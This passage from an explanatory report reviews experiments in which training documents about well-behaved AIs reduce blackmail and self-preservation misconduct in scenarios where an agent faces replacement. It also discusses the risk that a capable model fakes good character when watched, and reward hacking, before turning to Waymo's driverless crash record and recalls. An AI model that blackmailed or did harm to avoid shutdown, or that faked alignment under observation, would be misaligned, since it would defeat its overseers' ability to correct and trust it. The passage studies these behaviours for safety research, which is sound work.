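Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models had not yet received full safety training, so the figures are not comparable with the results for fine-tuning on advice. In a separate comparison, the blackmail rate kept falling as the researchers added more documents, up to 350 million tokens.

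Some of the most useful stories narrated how an AI set boundaries or handled criticism in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work as well.

Four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them first trained on the constitutional documents, went through reinforcement learning to test whether the effect lasts. The benefit of the documents persisted, and behaviour continued to improve. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. Long training on difficult programming tasks would be a harder test.

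### The same examples, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues used documents to change what a model learns from later examples. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second became more pro-American on political questions.

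The researchers then tested agents in scenarios like the blackmail one, where an AI could do harm to avoid being replaced. They first trained the models on documents explaining why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify any means, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations without tools. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, the combination cut misconduct from 68% to 5%. Fine-tuning alone, on answers that included the model's reasoning, cut it only to 48%. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the combination cut misconduct from 54% to 7%, and fine-tuning alone cut it to 14%.

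The documents contained 41 million tokens, and models trained on them needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for similar results. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. The documents also addressed self-preservation, the motive that the scenarios test, so the models mainly generalised from reading and conversation to action, and less from one moral subject to another.

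Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated both experiments. For the cheese case, they measured what the documents and the cheese examples achieve together beyond their separate effects:

extra effect = *T*(both) − *T*(examples only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither),

where *T* is how strongly the model shows the value. If the four scores are 60, 40, 50 and 40, the extra effect is 10. Across six models and two values, it was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama it appeared for American values but not for affordability. They lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so this is only an approximate repetition, but the effect looks much less regular than the original example suggests.

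The agent result held up better. In the paper's own training runs on Qwen2.5, the model misbehaved 6% of the time with the documents and 44% without them. Reversing 2% of the fine-tuning examples so that they showed bad conduct raised these rates to 31% and 65%. With 20% reversed, even the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as the original model.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

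In March 2026 OpenAI published a largely negative result. Its researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on as many documents about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and other reasoning. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

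On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the version trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between the three versions were smaller than in the original study, partly because all three already did well, and were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The pattern did not hold in seven tests of chat behaviour, one of which used real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tended to elicit deception. The versions trained on good and bad documents did about equally well on five of the tests. The version trained on bad documents did better on a test of sustained concern for human well-being, and the version trained on good documents did better on a blackmail scenario. On all seven tests, both did at least as well as the version trained without the documents.

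The researchers also tested the three versions as agents, on covert rule-breaking and on programming tasks that could be completed only by cheating. The version trained on good documents did best on the tests of collusion and falsified logs, and worst on a test that involved checking a long document. The three versions' average scores across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

To explain the chat results, OpenAI tentatively suggests that reading about misalignment in any form makes it more salient, so the model learns good conduct more readily during reinforcement learning. On this view, whether the AIs in the documents behave well matters less than whether the documents discuss misalignment at all. Further reinforcement learning improved chat behaviour on every test except blackmail. It also mattered more than the choice of documents, except on the questions closest to the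 documents.

### What could explain the disagreement

| Study | Documents | Amount (tokens) | Later training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Various AIs choosing well in high-stakes situations | 5.5 billion, or 500 million if added late | Chat fine-tuning and preference training, with safety examples | Choices between two actions |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | Up to 350 million | General chat examples; in one experiment, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Blackmail and similar temptations, plus a broader assessment |
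| Li and colleagues (agents) | Reasons for accepting replacement and avoiding harm | 41 million | Conversations showing the same values | Agents facing replacement |
| OpenAI | Tice and colleagues' documents | 340 million | Reasoning training without safety training | Choices between two actions, chat and agents |

Comparing the tests resolves part of the disagreement. When OpenAI used Tice and colleagues' questions, its results fell in the same order as theirs. Its good documents also helped in the blackmail scenario, the test Anthropic relied on most. The remaining disagreement is about how far the benefit spreads beyond such cases.

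Too little text is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI says 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Li and colleagues got large effects from 41 million. A model that gets much more training afterwards might still need more text.

The content of the documents could matter more. Tice and colleagues' documents describe what many different AIs did, and often why, while Anthropic's describe the character and principles of the model being trained. A model may apply a description of its own character more widely than a report about another AI. Li and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 sometimes reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm. Adding explanations to the rules cut this from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%.

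Later training is the other likely cause. In Li and colleagues' experiments, combining the documents with fine-tuning worked far better than using either alone, but OpenAI's models were not trained on examples of good conduct after the documents.

Baines and colleagues tested how much later training can undo the effect of such documents. In their invented world, a model assigns trading runs to ships' crews, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, which made up half the midtraining text. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same answer. When the methods conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured low cost reduced this to 13%.

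The formula for the odds makes this less surprising. If each of those 164 examples were only 10% more probable under the cost motive, together they would multiply that motive's odds by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million. Given that figure, it is surprising that the model still adhered to the charter as much as it did.

The documents' effect also depended on the type of later training. In another model, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning on the same kind of task. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew. This fits OpenAI's result, but Baines and colleagues used one artificial task and mostly trained each version only once.

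*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that training a model to be helpful weakened the compassion for animals it had learned from documents, while training it in programming did not. OpenAI's later training was largely in mathematics and programming, so it may not have erased what the documents taught.

The details of the method may also matter. Researchers at Google DeepMind got only bad results for weeks when midtraining Gemini 3 Flash, often with severe losses of ability. Their eventual version improved results on most of four safety tests that differed from its training data, while chat fine-tuning improved results on all four. One early set of documents repeated a plot in which somebody criticises Gemini and then realises it was right, and the researchers suspect this confused the model. A single negative result with one set of documents is therefore weak evidence against the whole approach.

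One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would make four versions of one pretrained model: one with no added documents, one trained on Tice and colleagues' good documents, one on documents explaining the developer's own principles, and one on documents about the same subjects in which AIs behave badly. They would then give one copy of each version reasoning training alone and another copy the same training with examples of good conduct mixed in, making eight models. If the documents' content matters most, the developer's principles should help even without the examples. If the later examples matter most, both sets of good documents should help only when the examples are included. If documents work by making the subject salient, the bad ones should help about as much as the good ones. Anthropic's published comparisons don't include bad documents as a control. The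 researchers should train each of the eight models several times and check whether the documents merely make the models better at recognising tests.

### Limits on what documents can teach

The main hope for documents is that they can teach conduct that developers cannot demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples. The documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone apply them.

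Documents have also failed to stop misconduct from spreading after narrow harmful training. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure with models that had learned reward hacking. But when a model was first trained on roughly 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, it did start to judge that way after learning to hack. *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one.

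A model can also learn what the documents say without acting on it. Google DeepMind's early models could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Baines and colleagues' model still endorsed the charter in chat about as readily after the 164 contrary examples as before. Asking a model about its principles is therefore a poor way to check whether midtraining has worked.

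### Whether a model would see through the documents

A capable model might work out that its developers invented these documents to shape it. It could then pretend to have the good character they describe whenever it is being watched. *Broadening the training set for alignment* warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a strong reasoner.

One answer is to add the documents before the model has learned to identify as a particular AI, so that no existing identity interferes with the character they describe. This may make the character easier to adopt, but a more capable model could still discover later where the character came from.

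There is also evidence that the documents do not need to be convincing to affect current models. Kutasov and colleagues' stories improved models' behaviour even though they were plainly fictional. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studied how models learn invented facts, found that realistic documents and credible sources mattered much less than consistency and clear repetition. Neither result covers a model that reasons at length about why it holds its values.

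A better protection is to avoid deception. Anthropic has published Claude's constitution, so an essay about it need not contain anything false, and a story labelled as fiction does not mislead anyone. The difficult cases are reports of things Claude supposedly did, and claims that it already has a character that the training is still meant to create.

Kutasov and colleagues found one sign that models may not fully identify with the character the documents describe. Their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. The gap could mean that the models were playing a part, or that they had only partly learned to see themselves as Claude.

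## Self-driving cars as a test in deployment

In 2022 Vance gave driving as an example of a task where good average performance is not enough. Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now runs more than 4,000 cars on American roads with nobody at the wheel. The cars' failures are unusually well documented, because companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and explain any safety recall.

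### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are approximate because they come from the rounded differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
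|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include crashes where another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

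*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) had found much the same over the first 56.7 million miles. The rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96% below the human rate, and none of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common than among human drivers. The study is Waymo's own research, but it passed peer review, and the reduction at intersections has stayed at 96% while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

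### How the human benchmark works

The benchmark uses police crash reports and state estimates of mileage for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Some areas are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 60% of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the benchmark is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 crashes per million miles. This weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift, applied to human drivers instead of training examples. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but the benchmark cannot correct for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

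Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the human benchmark to match. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmark for serious injuries, so this adjustment cannot have inflated the 95% figure. However, a few of Waymo's own crashes may be missing from the serious-injury category, because the company classifies a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time.

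The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that also compared its cars with recent human-driven models. Injury claims were 90% lower than for the recent models and 92% lower than for human-driven cars in general, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. No comparable figures exist for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

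Outside researchers can check the crash counts against reports to NHTSA, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage. The comparison also does not cover snow, because the cities get hardly any, or freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. By Vance's figure of one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause two or three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 7% chance of causing none. Those miles also combine many versions of the software, so they are only indirect evidence about the next version.

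### Failures in uncommon situations

Within a year, Waymo filed five recalls over how its cars behaved in uncommon situations. Waymo owns all the cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where they drive rather than a trip to a garage.

| Situation | Recall filed | Cars | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update, finished on 17 November 2025 |
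| Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, until a final repair is ready |
| Freeway construction zones | 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | Software update, finished on 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving, until a final repair is ready |
| Police directing traffic | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, finished on 6 November 2026 |

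The school-bus fault arose when two sensible aims conflicted. A car must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing, but Waymo had also designed its cars not to block buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that a software release in August 2025 changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while children might still be crossing. Waymo knew of no collisions from this fault but linked 12 traffic citations to it.

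NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. Its software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car only slowed down and kept going. A better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped, because the software had already detected the danger and the car responded wrongly.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

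The recall over police directions followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver can easily remember a stop signal while the person giving it is out of sight.

Another failure showed that asking for help works poorly when many cars ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this. Waymo later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that answers were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Plaut's proposal that agents ask for help has the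 same weakness.

### Whether the repairs held

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished the update. The Austin school district said one occurred on 1 December 2025, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

This shows that the update did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, while the inquiry opened nearly a year after it, and the fleet had grown by then. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 40 in the eight school months after it, two thirds would have come after the update, but the monthly number would have halved. NHTSA has not published the counts needed to calculate the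 real rates.

Later incidents may also have had other causes. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The software had stopped the car and requested human help, as advocates of caution recommend. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

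The freeway repair failed more clearly. Waymo's June update was meant to help its cars better recognise construction zones, give those zones more priority and slow down near them. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a further software change on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

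California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. A spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the repeated incursions were an "imminent hazard" and had continued after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Another car had apparently tried to get around a rolling roadblock by the highway police. Within a week, Waymo had stopped using freeways nationwide.

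The sequence resembles what happened to KataGo, which learned to beat one form of an attack and then lost to another. The resemblance may be superficial, because Waymo has not said whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as those in the spring, and the November recall also covers a newer generation of its driving system.

These failures are far from independent. Waymo's filings describe about 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones, at least 15 of them on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same set of cones, whereas a human driver who misreads a closure usually does so alone. Three entries three days after an update are therefore weak evidence of how often the updated cars fail in general, because they may be one failure repeated three times.

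### Widening what the cars have practised

A large fleet records rare events quickly. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. At three million miles a week, they would meet a once-in-a-million-miles situation about three times a week, but a once-in-100-million-miles situation only about every eight months. Engineers can search the records for these events, work out what went wrong, and use them to train and test the next version. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault this way, by investigating a rise in the number of its cars passing buses and tracing it to the change in prediction.

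This way of learning is dangerous when the rare event is a child crossing in front of a bus, because a car could hit the child before retraining corrects the mistake. Christiano thought retraining was enough in a low-stakes setting, but here the stakes are high. Waymo's school-bus mistakes did no harm, partly because of luck.

Simulation lets developers test their systems on such events without danger. They can create many variants of a recorded encounter by changing the speed of the car behind, the position of a bus or the moment when a child steps out. They can also reconstruct crashes that involved only human drivers. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive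 than it looks, because a car that doesn't speed or run red lights will avoid starting most crashes.

Generative models can also produce scenes that no car has recorded. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator, built on a Google DeepMind model, that can generate camera and laser-sensor data for events such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. As with other generated data, however, somebody has to think of the event first. The school-bus fault needed only an ordinary bus and a car that calculated it was blocking the bus. Developers could have included many scenes with school buses and many with blocked buses without testing the two rules against each other.

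Broader coverage probably helps. In the simulated driving study, for example, urban training improved driving in urban rain. But Waymo has not published an experiment that separates the effects of more driving, more simulation, better sensors and hand-written rules, so its crash record can't show how much of the improvement came from broader data.

### Keeping the cars out of unfamiliar conditions

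Developers can also avoid a shift, instead of preparing for it, by restricting the conditions in which a car may drive itself. The industry calls these conditions the car's operational design domain, and they can include particular streets, speeds, weather and times of day. With *p* as the training distribution and *q* as the distribution in use, adding data raises *p*(*x*) for difficult inputs, while a restriction lowers *q*(*x*), ideally to zero. Both reduce the ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), but only the restriction works without the car learning to handle those inputs.

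Regulators set some of the limits on where self-driving cars can operate. California's permit confines Waymo to listed areas, which until November 2025 were the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in the south, mainly the city of Los Angeles. The state then expanded these areas, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The state's 2026 rules also let local officials keep the cars out of an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

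Waymo sets other limits on its cars itself, and can do so much faster than it can write and test new software. On the same day as the incident in April 2026, it restricted driving near possible floods, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. The Austin school district asked Waymo for a similar limit, to keep the cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it had agreed to the district's request.

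Restricting where and when the cars drive makes the service smaller. Before the pause, Waymo had driven on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Restrictions also work only when the operator can set them in advance. Freeways are on every map and storms are usually in the forecast, but a crew can put out cones in minutes, and an officer can step into any intersection. The car has to recognise those situations itself, or the operator has to stop using the whole road, as Waymo has now done with freeways.

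### What kind of evidence this is

Not every recall shows a neural network failing to generalise. A Waymo car combines networks with maps, rules, several kinds of sensor and remote staff, and some of its failures came from conflicting priorities or human error. The failure to recognise construction zones looks most like a network failing on unfamiliar inputs, but Waymo also blamed the priority given to other hazards.

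Much of the 95% reduction could come from steady performance on familiar streets, where networks have always been strongest, and not from any special ability to handle unfamiliar situations. Waymo notes that speeding, drunkenness and distraction are among the leading causes of fatal crashes, and that its cars are designed not to speed and cannot be drunk or distracted. A driver of ordinary skill who never did any of these things would also beat the human average by a wide margin.

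Human drivers also make mistakes in uncommon situations. They drive into floods, and in Austin five other vehicles went past the bus. To tell whether Waymo is worse than people at stopping for school buses, we would need the rate at which each fails to stop. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the first recall, but the filing does not include them.

The good average is still real. If each of the 24 entries into closed lanes had a 1 in 200 chance of killing a road worker, together they would account for 0.12 expected deaths, which is small compared with the 55 serious crashes that Waymo estimates its cars have avoided on city streets. But the lower average risk mostly benefits ordinary road users, while road workers bear the risk of this failure. Because every car runs much the same software, another mistaken update could raise the risk to those workers across the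 whole fleet within days.
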